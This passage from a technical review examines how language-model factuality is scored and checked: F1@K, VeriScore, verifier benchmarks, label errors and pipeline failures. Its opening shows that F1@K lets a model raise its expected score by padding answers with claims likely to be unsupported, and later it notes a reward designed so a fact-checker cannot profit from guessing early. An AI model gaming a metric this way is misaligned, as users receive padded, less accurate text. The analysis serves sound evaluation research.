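The longest biography wins despite its 14 unsupported claims. The reason is easier to see once the formula is simplified. While $S$ is at most $K$,

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{|C| + K}$$

Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being judged supported is above $S/(|C|+K)$, which is half the current score. For the 20-claim biography that is 35%, so a model could improve its expected F1@26 by adding claims that are more likely to be judged unsupported than supported. Under precision alone, a new claim would need a chance above 80%. Once a response has $K$ supported claims, recall can't rise and this incentive disappears.

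Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer responses. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and an older version 56.0, and they attribute the gap to the newer version's shorter answers. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that factual precision falls as responses get longer, mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably.

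Researchers also define the score differently. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models for long-form factuality, uses a budget of 100 and prompts for as many details as possible. *Only Say What You Know* runs VeriScore with GPT-5 and sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims rather than of all claims. The recall formula in *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts every claim, supported or not, which would raise the 20-claim biography's score from 0.70 to 0.78. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, even when they share a name.

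### Two verdicts or three

VeriScore began with three verdicts. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against their search results:

| Label by hand | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 176 |
| Contradicted | 9 |
| Inconclusive, because the results don't settle part of the claim | 128 |
| Inconclusive, because the results disagree | 7 |

Song and colleagues merged every label except "supported" into a single "unsupported" label because contradictions were rare and language models did worse when the prompt offered three labels. This makes the metric simple and strict, but the score doesn't distinguish false claims from claims nobody has written about.

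In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, to measure the models' factual knowledge beyond what standard tests cover. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million of them, starting with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each new article to further subjects. To check an article, a smaller model extracted up to ten claims and compared them with Wikipedia or with pages from a list of 133 reputable websites. The program searched only for the article's subject, so that false details in the article couldn't affect the search.

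The verifier's prompt includes the rule "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence" and three worked examples. For a claim that a school opened in 1920, the verdict is "refuted" if the evidence gives 1850 as the opening year, but "insufficient" if the evidence is only that the school is in Paris and teaches art. According to Saeed and Razniewski, a verifier without this rule would count missing evidence as contradiction and overstate the number of false claims. Their program also changed a "refuted" verdict to "insufficient" whenever the verifier's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". This affected 2.3% of the initial "refuted" verdicts.

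In a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5-mini articles, Wikipedia had pages on 567 of the subjects. Across those articles, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence. A rule that penalised every claim not found to be supported would penalise almost a third of them, while a rule that penalised only refuted claims would penalise about one in eighty.

The two rules also give very different figures. The articles have a factual precision of 68.4% by FActScore's definition. Saeed and Razniewski report a "precision" of 97.1%, which is the share of supported claims among those that were either supported or refuted.

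An invented detail will usually count as insufficient, because reference works rarely contradict such details explicitly. No encyclopedia includes the fact that Huang did *not* draw his company's logo, for example. The 1.2% is therefore not an estimate of how many claims are false.

Saeed and Razniewski attribute the unverifiable claims mainly to gaps in the evidence. The share of claims that were supported fell from 84.6% in articles two links from the starting point to 56.0% in articles six links away. The share with insufficient evidence rose from 14.4% to 43.0%, while the refuted share stayed at about 1%. But models probably also know less about obscure subjects, and if they invented more claims about them, the figures could look much the same. The results show that claims lacked sufficient evidence far more often than they were refuted, but not how many of the claims without sufficient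 evidence are true.

### Better queries, longer searches and abstention

Newer systems are designed to search better, so that they less often find no evidence for or against a claim. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query, including any false detail. JointCQ, the fact-checker from Xu and colleagues, instead targets each query at the detail most likely to be wrong. For a claim about when a building was completed, it searches for the year of completion.

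Xu and colleagues trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to write both the claims and their queries. A larger model produced the training examples and then filtered them. Each claim had to follow from the question and answer and make sense on its own, and together the claims had to cover everything checkable. Each query had to be relevant, concise and natural. Only 62% of claims made sense on their own at the first attempt, while the pass rate for each of the other tests was above 90%. The final training set had just 1,800 examples.

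When Xu and colleagues searched for the claims themselves rather than using separate queries, F1 for detecting hallucinated sentences fell by 4.8 points. This F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught, and has no budget $K$. On 1,000 English and Chinese answers, JointCQ correctly classified 74.2% as hallucinated or not, compared with 71.4% for FacTool, an earlier pipeline. On 206 Chinese questions from the HalluQA benchmark, JointCQ scored 80.6% and the best earlier system scored 78.2%, a difference of five answers.

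JointCQ searches once per claim, even if the results are useless. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide after each result whether to search again, open a page or give a verdict. It can make up to 30 searches and page visits, and chooses among four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information. To keep the test realistic, the researchers blocked fact-checking websites and any page published after the claim.

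Training had two stages. In the first, a larger model investigated claims while GPT-5.1 reviewed its steps and corrected poor searches and premature verdicts. The small model then learned to imitate 4,361 investigations that had ended in the right verdict. The second stage used reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims that the small model had got wrong at least once in three attempts. A correct verdict earned 1 point, correct formatting 0.05 and efficient searching up to 0.15. The efficiency bonus required more than three searches or visits, so the model couldn't earn it by guessing early. The bonus halved for every two searches or visits beyond the shortest correct attempt that qualified.

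Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 70.4%, compared with 57.7% after the first stage and 50.6% for the original model with the same tools. GPT-5.4 with its own web search reached 65.0%. But OpenFC had trained on other claims from three of the six benchmarks, and its lead over GPT-5.4 comes almost entirely from those:

| Average accuracy | OpenFC | GPT-5.4 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Three benchmarks used in OpenFC's training | 84.1% | 73.8% |
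| Three other benchmarks | 56.7% | 56.1% |

Matching a much larger model on unfamiliar benchmarks is still a good result for a model as small as OpenFC. But it suggests that much of what OpenFC learned is specific to the kinds of claims and labels in its training data.

Even a long search will sometimes not find enough evidence for a verdict, and a fact-checker needs to detect when this happens. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that its own verdict is right. The system retrieves passages from Wikipedia by both keyword and meaning, and a language model writes 16 candidate verdicts, each based on a random selection of the passages. An NLI model scores the candidates, mainly by how strongly their passages entail the claim. A small statistical model then converts this score and other signals, such as how many candidates agree, into a probability.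 If the probability is below 0.60 or the NLI-based score is below 0.55, the system answers "uncertain".

On FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, the language model alone reached 74.5% accuracy and the full system reached 84.7%. Accuracy fell to 76.2% without the NLI model's selection and to 77.5% without the probability estimate. The estimate also made the system's stated confidence more trustworthy. Dixit and Pandey measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The score was 0.161 without the estimate and 0.083 with it.

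Most errors in a sample of 250 were overly cautious verdicts, in which a claim with a definite label was judged "uncertain". If a training reward treated "uncertain" as "unsupported", it would wrongly reject the true claims among them.

### Time and cost

All these steps take time. Rajendhran and colleagues counted what VeriScore needs for a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims:

- 14 model calls to extract the claims
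- 23 web searches
- 23 model calls to reach the verdicts

Checking each response takes 60 calls and about 100 seconds. When Song and colleagues used commercial models for every model call, checking 400 responses cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each at 2024 prices. Smaller open models eliminate most of that cost, but not the cost of the searches.

This is tolerable for a one-off evaluation, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy samples. If each update uses 32 prompts with 8 responses each, scoring the 256 responses one after another would take seven hours. Running the checks in parallel would shorten the wait, but each update would still need nearly 5,900 searches, and a run of 300 updates would need almost 1.8 million.

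VeriFastScore reduces the work by searching once per sentence and giving all the results, together with the response, to a single model with 8 billion parameters, which lists the claims and their verdicts in one pass. It is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and its scores for individual responses correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. The two agree less closely on single claims. Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66%, gave a different one on 18%, and missed 15%. It was trained on VeriScore's verdicts, so it probably repeats some of VeriScore's mistakes.

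JointCQ is faster still. It needed about five model calls per answer, compared with 13 for FacTool, and processed 200 answers in ten minutes on four high-end graphics cards. Searching took half of that time. OpenFC, by contrast, averages nine searches and page visits per claim, or about 180 for a biography with 20 claims.

A checker can retrieve evidence from a fixed collection of documents instead of using a search engine. *FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google searches with a Wikipedia retriever to save money. The number of supported claims per response still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but the number of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82. The change of evidence source therefore affected the unsupported counts more, and a penalty relies on those counts.

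## How often are verdicts wrong when the evidence is in hand?

The best verifiers misjudge about a fifth of claims even when they are given the document to check each claim against. That figure comes from LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark, and excludes errors in extracting claims or finding evidence. It is an average over supported and unsupported claims. The benchmark counts any disagreement with its human labels as a false rejection or false acceptance, although some of those labels are wrong.

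### Two scores that hide the kind of error

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to a verifier's performance on supported and on unsupported claims. The other common score, macro F1, is the average of two F1 scores, one for each label. For the label "supported",

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of supported claims accepted, $FP$ the number of unsupported claims accepted and $FN$ the number of supported claims flagged. The F1 for "unsupported" uses the same formula with the labels exchanged.

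Suppose a lenient and a strict verifier each judge 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims:

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| False acceptances | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Macro F1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The two verifiers have the same balanced accuracy and macro F1, but they would behave very differently as penalties. In a set of 1,000 claims of which 900 are supported, the lenient verifier would penalise 90 supported claims and the strict one 360. Balanced accuracy would still be 75% for both. Macro F1 depends on the mix of claims, so it would fall to 0.70 for the lenient verifier and 0.54 for the strict one, but readers still couldn't tell from that score alone which type of error caused the fall.

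### Current verifiers

The LLM-AggreFact test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. The leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across the datasets, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck averages 77.4%. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that this model was in first place when the leaderboard opened.

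*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that by 15 November 2026, the top five published averages ranged from 78.5% to 79.5%. All five belong to decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The best published score has risen by only about two points since the leaderboard opened.

Hobbs and Hinson also tested their own system, GauntletScore, which puts each claim to up to three models and counts evidence against it only when two of them agree. It scored 79.5%, level with the leader. The 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, so the order of the top systems means little. The two researchers sell GauntletScore, and the labels are public, so any of these models may have seen them in training. But unlike the leaderboard, they report both error rates:

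| Verifier | False rejections | False acceptances | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 18.1% | 22.8% | 79.5% |
| Decision model A alone | 10.9% | 33.4% | 77.9% |
| Decision model B alone | 11.6% | 33.7% | 77.3% |
| General-purpose frontier model alone (2,992 claims) | 20.3% | 20.5% | 79.6% |

The decision models accept a third of unsupported claims. The frontier model accepts fewer of these but rejects about twice as many supported claims.

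A checker with higher balanced accuracy can still be wrong in a larger share of its flags. In RAGTruth, the largest of the datasets, 92% of claims are supported. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy there is 87.8%, and decision model A's is 85.8%. Based on the error rates, GauntletScore flagged about 2,280 supported claims and 1,150 unsupported ones, so two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Decision model A flagged about 1,100 supported claims and 1,000 unsupported ones, so about half of its flags were wrong.

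One of GauntletScore's rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. Across the whole benchmark, it rejected 107 supported claims and only 29 unsupported ones. When both decision models were confident that a claim was supported, 98.7% of verdicts were right. This happened for 5,911 claims, a fifth of the total.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, one of the leading decision models, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims, 45 from each of 11 datasets. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, well within the margin of error. But Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for Astra. The study's other counts imply that Jev rejected about 18% of the supported claims and Astra about 27%. Jev cost 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra $8.93.

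Astra may be strict partly because Do Rosario and Atef told both models to flag a claim if any materially important part was missing from the evidence. Astra usually answered without hidden reasoning. A higher reasoning setting barely changed its accuracy, but they did not try a prompt that invited reasoning. Jev scored well below its 78.7% on the leaderboard, so the choice of claims and prompt can matter more than the gaps between leading models.

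Much worse results come from Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, who tested six ways of detecting hallucinations on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model rates its own answer | 0.688 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.638 |
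| NLI classifier | 0.584 |
| Spread of meanings among the samples | 0.527 |
| Language model as judge | 0.510 |
| Retrieval followed by NLI | 0.454 |

Cherif reversed the scores of the last three methods after finding that they ran in the wrong direction. For retrieval with NLI, the reversal made the pooled result worse, since the original direction would give 0.546. The method barely separates right answers from wrong ones in either direction.

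HalluScan is a weak test of a verifier that has evidence, because only one of its three question sets comes with source passages. The NLI classifier scored just 0.41 even on that set. The share of hallucinated answers ranged from 2.5% to 93% across the three sets, so the pooled figures partly measure whether a method can tell the sets apart. The results are a reason not to run an entailment model without suitable evidence, but we can infer little from them about the systems on the leaderboard.

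### Errors in judging whole systems

Developers often use a verifier to estimate how much a model hallucinates. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, showed that when two verifiers have nearly the same balanced accuracy, one can overestimate hallucination while the other underestimates it. They tested two OpenAI models and three versions of MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact's validation claims. Those models are now outdated, but their errors trade off in the same way as those of the 2026 systems.

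The clearest case is a set of interview summaries written by six systems:

| | Human labels | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | – | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| False rejections | – | 3.7% | 25.1% |
| False acceptances | – | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Unsupported claims per system | 19–20% | 6–13% | 30–36% |
| Summaries with an unsupported claim, one system | 49% | 19% | 79% |

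GPT-4 Turbo greatly overestimated the quality of the systems, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa greatly underestimated it. These errors are larger for whole summaries, because a summary fails if even one of its claims is flagged.

The direction of the error also depends on the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated hallucination in the interview summaries, but all the verifiers tended to overestimate it on RAGTruth. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to specialist questions, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 31.5% of supported claims and accepted 46.9% of unsupported ones. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rejected 46.8% of supported claims and accepted 33.2% of unsupported ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a verifier will be equally strict on different kinds of text.

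The two verifiers also flagged different claims. On five of 14 datasets (counting RAGTruth as four), fewer than half of the claims flagged by either were flagged by both. When Godbole and Jia used them to compare pairs of systems, GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of the comparisons wrong and MiniCheck 20%, either missing a statistically significant difference or finding one that the human labels did not show. Neither verifier reversed a significant difference, so large gaps between systems are more trustworthy than small gaps or absolute rates.

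Adjusting the threshold can make estimates of the hallucination rate more accurate. On RAGTruth's question-answering claims, these estimates were off by 14.4 points on average before adjustment. Choosing the threshold that best matched the human-annotated rate for one system cut the average error for the other systems to 3.4 points, but choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy raised it to 20.2 points.

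### Paraphrases, near-copies and scattered evidence

Both kinds of error vary with how closely a claim's wording matches the document. Godbole and Jia measured this as the share of the claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document. Verifiers more often rejected supported claims when this overlap was low, and more often accepted unsupported claims when it was high. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. A faithful paraphrase is therefore more likely to be penalised than a near-copy with one wrong detail.

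GauntletScore's results suggest that this weakness persists. Its false rejection rate was 35% on one-sentence news summaries that paraphrase heavily and 29% on claims from Wikipedia, compared with 5% on longer news summaries. In a sample of its errors on the Wikipedia claims, most false rejections involved a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. AI agents read this sample, and no person checked their work.

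Godbole and Jia also measured the effect of splitting documents into chunks, which can separate pieces of evidence. They ran the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on whole documents and then on 500-token chunks. Chunking raised false rejections from 15.7% to 35.7% on the Wikipedia claims. Averaged over all 14 datasets, it raised false rejections from 16.0% to 20.5% and lowered false acceptances from 30.6% to 27.7%.

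Few claims in LLM-AggreFact need more than finding the right passage. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 claims and sorted the explanations by type of reasoning. Matching the claim to a passage was by far the most common type, and step-by-step checking appeared in at most 0.9% of any dataset's claims. They discarded the 21% of cases where the model disagreed with the human label, which probably removed some of the harder reasoning. Even so, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier can calculate or combine facts. In one example, MiniCheck rejected the claim that water boils at 100 °C because the document gave the boiling point as 212 °F.

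Error patterns also vary by subject. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a one-billion-parameter verifier. Its most common error on general claims was accepting them because they shared wording with the document. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from excessive caution. For example, it rejected a correct claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. Larger verifiers may make different mistakes.

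### Errors in the human labels

All these error rates depend on the annotators being right. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested this on claims from 14 benchmarks: the 11 in LLM-AggreFact and three that involve scientific claims, facts from several pages, or complex formats such as tables. They looked for bad labels in four steps:

1. They filtered out claims that nobody could verify on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and claims that nearly copied the document. This left 1,749 examples, balanced between the two labels.
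2. Four language models judged each example. At least one of them disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases.
3. Another model checked the reasoning behind the disputed verdicts for completeness, coherence and soundness. In 344 cases it passed all three checks.
4. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of those cases.

The human label was wrong in 117 of the 344 cases, the language model was clearly wrong in only 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. The mislabelled cases make up 6.7% of all 1,749 examples, and the ambiguous ones make up 9.1%. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the full benchmarks, because they filtered and balanced the sample and did not review every example.

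The ambiguous cases fall into four main groups:

- **Context (38%):** the document is incomplete or indirect. It may give only a surname when the claim gives a full name.
- **Language (30%):** a word or sentence has more than one reasonable reading.
- **Knowledge (20%):** the verdict requires a fact missing from the document, such as that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.
- **Numbers (10%):** the verdict depends on rounding, for example whether 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000.

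Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous examples into a separate set called GrayFacts. The rest, with corrected labels, became ClearFacts. They then tested 12 language models and MiniCheck. For the ranking they left out the four models that had helped to find the errors. These are the top five of the remaining nine:

| Model | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
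| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 | 3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 | 4 |

These models are old, but the changes show how much the labels can affect a comparison. Every score rose by at least seven points, far more than the gaps between today's leaders on LLM-AggreFact. Some of the rise was inevitable, because the researchers corrected or removed only examples where a language model's verdict differed from the label. The method may also favour models that reason like the four used to find those examples, and o1 has the same developer as two of them.

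MiniCheck initially ranked high partly because it agreed with the original labels on ambiguous claims. Its macro F1 on GrayFacts was 30.9, compared with 9.4 for o1. These low scores result largely from how the researchers chose the GrayFacts examples. They also reflect a difference in strictness, since o1 accepted about 85% of the ambiguous claims and MiniCheck 56%. When the prompt included nine worked examples, o1's acceptance rate fell to about 60%. The worked examples also raised o1's macro F1 on ClearFacts to 88.7, the best result in the study, and improved all but one of the other language models.

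### What a label of "unsupported" is worth

The review reduced the number of examples labelled "not attributable", which corresponds to "unsupported", from 869 to 693, and raised the number labelled "attributable" from 872 to 897. The "attributable" group grew even though it lost ambiguous examples, so at least 70 of the 117 wrong labels must have been supported claims marked as unsupported. On the original benchmark, a verifier's correct acceptance of one of these claims would have been counted as a false acceptance.

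The procedure probably exaggerates the imbalance. If an annotator and all four models wrongly accepted a claim, nobody reviewed it. Verifiers of that period accepted unsupported claims more often than they rejected supported ones, so they were more likely to dispute an "unsupported" label. The reviewers also read the model's argument before deciding, which may have swayed them.

Even so, the findings cast doubt on some results that depend on a few unsupported claims. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the number of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21. GauntletScore has its largest lead on this dataset, where it caught 33 of the 57 claims labelled unsupported, compared with 21 for decision model A. If those labels are as unreliable as the sample's, some of the extra claims it caught may be supported. Without this dataset, GauntletScore's average lead over decision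 model A falls from 1.7 points to 0.9.

Much of the apparent verifier error on ExpertQA may also come from claims that lack context or have doubtful labels. The leading systems of 2026 all score about 60% on the dataset, not far above chance. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck also had a balanced accuracy of 60% there, but a macro F1 of 78.8 on the ExpertQA examples in ClearFacts, though the measures differ and the cleaning made the set easier. In a trial on 100 ExpertQA claims, the filter removed 63 as impossible to verify on their own.

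Even with correct labels, a claim marked "unsupported" can be true, especially when the evidence is only a short reference answer. For example, the reference answer "1998" doesn't support the true statement that Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google that year. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human labels for the factual correctness of 900 answers and compared them with automatic labels. An NLI model that required the reference to support the whole answer mostly erred by marking correct answers as hallucinated. Language models made the same kind of error when asked to judge support. In most cases, asking them to judge factual correctness instead reduced these errors and brought their labels closer to the human ones.

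## How often does the whole pipeline err on verifiable prompts, and at which step?

A fact-checker that has to find its own evidence makes more errors than one that is given the evidence, but the search does not cause all of them. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through one fact-checker. The system's verdicts matched the benchmark labels for 73% of claims when it searched a small collection of passages that annotators had picked, and for 52% when it searched full collections of Wikipedia and web pages.

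### The same claims with two collections

The study uses 100 claims from FEVER and 93 from FEVER 2.0, whose claims people wrote to mislead fact-checkers. Both benchmarks use Wikipedia as evidence and have the usual three labels. The other 100 are real-world claims from AVeriTeC, which uses web pages as evidence and has a fourth label for conflicting evidence. The claims were ready-made, so the study does not cover extraction errors.

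The fact-checker searches by keyword and by meaning, and passes up to eight passages to a verifier, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The verifier gives a verdict on the claim and marks whether each passage supports or refutes it. Validation rules then check the verdict and can replace it with "not enough evidence".

The small collections held 46 passages for FEVER and 52 for FEVER 2.0. For each AVeriTeC claim, they held the questions and answers that annotators had written about it. The full collections held 5.4 million Wikipedia pages and 72,768 archived web documents. This is where the errors arose:

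| Where the error arose | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the evidence was missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed some of the evidence | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but some did not reach the verifier | 2 | 3 |
| The verifier had all the evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The program failed, for example through a malformed reply | 4 | 2 |
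| The Wikipedia claim had the label "not enough evidence" | 16 | 51 |
| The annotations cite no page to trace | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **78** | **142** |

"Evidence" here means what the annotators used. Other passages could sometimes have settled the claim, so missing evidence did not necessarily cause the error. For AVeriTeC's full collections, the researchers could check only whether retrieval had returned a passage from every cited page, and some of those passages may have been the wrong ones.

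### Abstentions despite complete evidence

With the small collections, the verifier received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. Most of the remaining errors were abstentions. The system returned "not enough evidence" for 34 claims that the benchmarks label supported or refuted, although it had complete evidence for 33 of them. The verifier itself abstained on 15 of those 33. It gave a different verdict on the other 18, which the validation rules then changed to "not enough evidence".

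The verifier seems to have required more explicit evidence than the annotators did. It did not treat a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction as refuting the claim that the film is horror. When the evidence traced an AVeriTeC claim to a satirical website, it replied that the passages didn't address the event itself. In another case, it didn't divide one number by another to check a percentage. Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed these explanations, and nobody validated them independently. The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

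By the benchmark labels, 26 of these 33 claims are false and seven are true. A rule that penalises every claim without a "supported" verdict would correctly penalise the 26 but also wrongly penalise the seven. A rule that penalises only refuted claims would penalise none of the 33.

### What the validation rules cost

The validation rules are meant to stop the system from giving a verdict that it can't back up with a passage. This is what each one did with the small collections:

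| Rule | What it requires | Verdicts overturned | Correct verdicts lost | Correct verdicts gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | At least one passage that the verifier marked, with confidence of 0.6 or more, as pointing the same way as the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage | For "supported", evidence that covers what the claim asserts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | A "conflicting" verdict if, and only if, passages point both ways | 5 | 0 | 3 |
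| Attribution | For claims about what someone said, a second model call that confirms the speaker, the statement and the time | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The remaining nine overturned verdicts were wrong both before and after. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy was on AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65. Because 66 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims are refuted, a program that always answered "refuted" would have got one more right.

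The attribution rule caused most of the errors because a list of reporting verbs triggers it. The word "declared" triggered a review of a claim about the first coronavirus case in a Wisconsin county. The

 claim "35% of revenue goes to states" also went to review, apparently because the rule matched "states" as a verb. Pavlíček and colleagues accept that this defect needs repair, but argue that the accuracy score alone would have hidden it because the result looked like that of a verifier that abstains too often.

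The stance rule also caught verdicts that contradicted the verifier's own reasoning. For example, one false claim says that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The verifier treated the evidence as refuting this claim, both in its reasoning and in its mark for the passage, but gave "supported" as its verdict. The rule changed the verdict to "not enough evidence". This happened with five false claims, and taking the verdict from the passage marks would have given the right label every time. The accuracy score still counts the changed verdicts as errors, but under a strict penalty the rule prevented five false acceptances.

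The same rule rejected two true claims that needed two passages combined to support them, because it required all the support to come from a single passage. Many entailment models have the same problem because they take only the best chunk. The rules overturned ten correct verdicts in total, and only these two were on true claims. The other eight were refutations of false claims. Losing them would make no difference to a strict penalty, but a penalty on refuted claims only would miss those false claims.

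Other models made similar errors. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten verifiers identical passages for the 293 claims and applied the same rules except the attribution rule. Depending on the verifier, between 8% and 38% of the 215 supported or refuted claims ended as "not enough evidence". The 9-billion-parameter model had the lowest share, and a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family had 13%. Across the ten models, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and added 22. The net effect per model ranged from four correct verdicts gained to 15 lost, so a rule tuned on one verifier may work badly with another. The researchers did not check whether these passages contained all the evidence, so some abstentions may have been justified.

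### Searching the full collections

With the full collections, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Small collections | Full collections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | −19.0 points |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | −17.2 points |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | −29.0 points |

On the two Wikipedia benchmarks, the fall came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough evidence". The system judged 49 of these claims correctly with the small collections and only 14 with the full ones. For 39 of these claims, the small collections contained nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. The full Wikipedia has pages on the subject, and the verifier usually responded with a definite verdict. Worse search does not explain the fall. Complete evidence reached the verifier for 109 of the 128 claims that had any, compared with 127 with the small collections, but the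 system judged 101 of the 128 correctly in both conditions.

The researchers did not check those verdicts against the passages, so some may be justified, and others may be errors of the kind that loosely related passages tend to cause.

On AVeriTeC, missing evidence is a more likely cause. Only 39 of the 99 claims with cited pages had all of those pages in the collection. The search found every cited page for nine claims, and the verifier received every cited page for six. The system refuted 20 of the 66 false claims, down from 42, and accepted 14 of the 21 true claims, down from 17. A strict penalty would therefore have applied to a third of the true claims, though 21 is a small sample.

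Three methods that searched more each recovered at most a few points of the loss: one asked the model whether it had enough evidence, one planned questions in advance, and one was an agent that chose its own searches. The agent made eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search, and its accuracy on 714 new Wikipedia claims was 1.5 points lower (95% interval −5.2 to +2.1). The model had not been specifically trained to search, whereas OpenFC's gains came from such training.

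Differences of a few points mean little in this study because the team used all 293 claims to develop the system and its verdicts were not fully repeatable. When the researchers reran the single search with the randomness setting at zero, the verdict changed for 20 claims with the small collections and 32 with the full ones, although the verifier received the same input in all but one case. In training, a verifier like this could give the same response different rewards.

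Dixit and Pandey classified 250 of their own system's errors by hand and found that retrieval failures were the largest group. Most of these involved a page about a different person or thing with a similar name, and the system was more confident in these errors than in any other kind. But they had deliberately sampled errors from all confidence levels, so the size of each group doesn't show how common it normally is. Giving the system the correct documents raised its accuracy on FEVER only from 84.7% to 86.8%. On HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, it raised accuracy from 61.4% to 73.3%, so retrieval seems to matter more when the evidence is spread across articles.

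### An audit of VeriScore's verdicts

The claims in these benchmarks were written by people or taken from public debate. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore on text from language models in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a study that retrained five methods for improving factuality.

The researchers took 50 claims from each of six models: five retrained models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model without retraining. Of the 300 claims, 200 came from biographies and 100 from answers to general requests. The researchers balanced the sample so that VeriScore had accepted about half of the claims and rejected the rest. They also balanced it between claims that a language model had judged relevant to the prompt and those it had judged irrelevant.

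Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. They read up to ten search results per claim and judged whether these supported it, ignoring their own knowledge. An answer of "can't tell" counted as unsupported, as in VeriScore.

The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled. On the 203 claims where they agreed, VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted, but only 65% of those it rejected.

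The 84% does not apply to ordinary text, where accepted and rejected claims are not evenly split. It also leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably harder. The figures for each verdict are more useful, because the researchers sampled accepted and rejected claims separately. If VeriScore accepts 20 claims in a response and rejects 10, then at these rates three or four of the rejected claims have support in the search results, and factual precision is about 76% instead of the measured 67%.

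The audit also gives a rough idea of VeriScore's error rates. For 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims, the figures would be:

| | Search results support the claim | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| **VeriScore accepts** | 97 | 3 |
| **VeriScore rejects** | 35 | 65 |

VeriScore would then reject 27% of supported claims (35 of 132) and accept 4% of unsupported ones (3 of 68). That makes it a strict verifier, at least on text from these models.

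These figures are based on whether the search results supported each claim, so rejecting a true but unsupported claim counted as correct. The share of rejected claims that are true could therefore be well above 35%.

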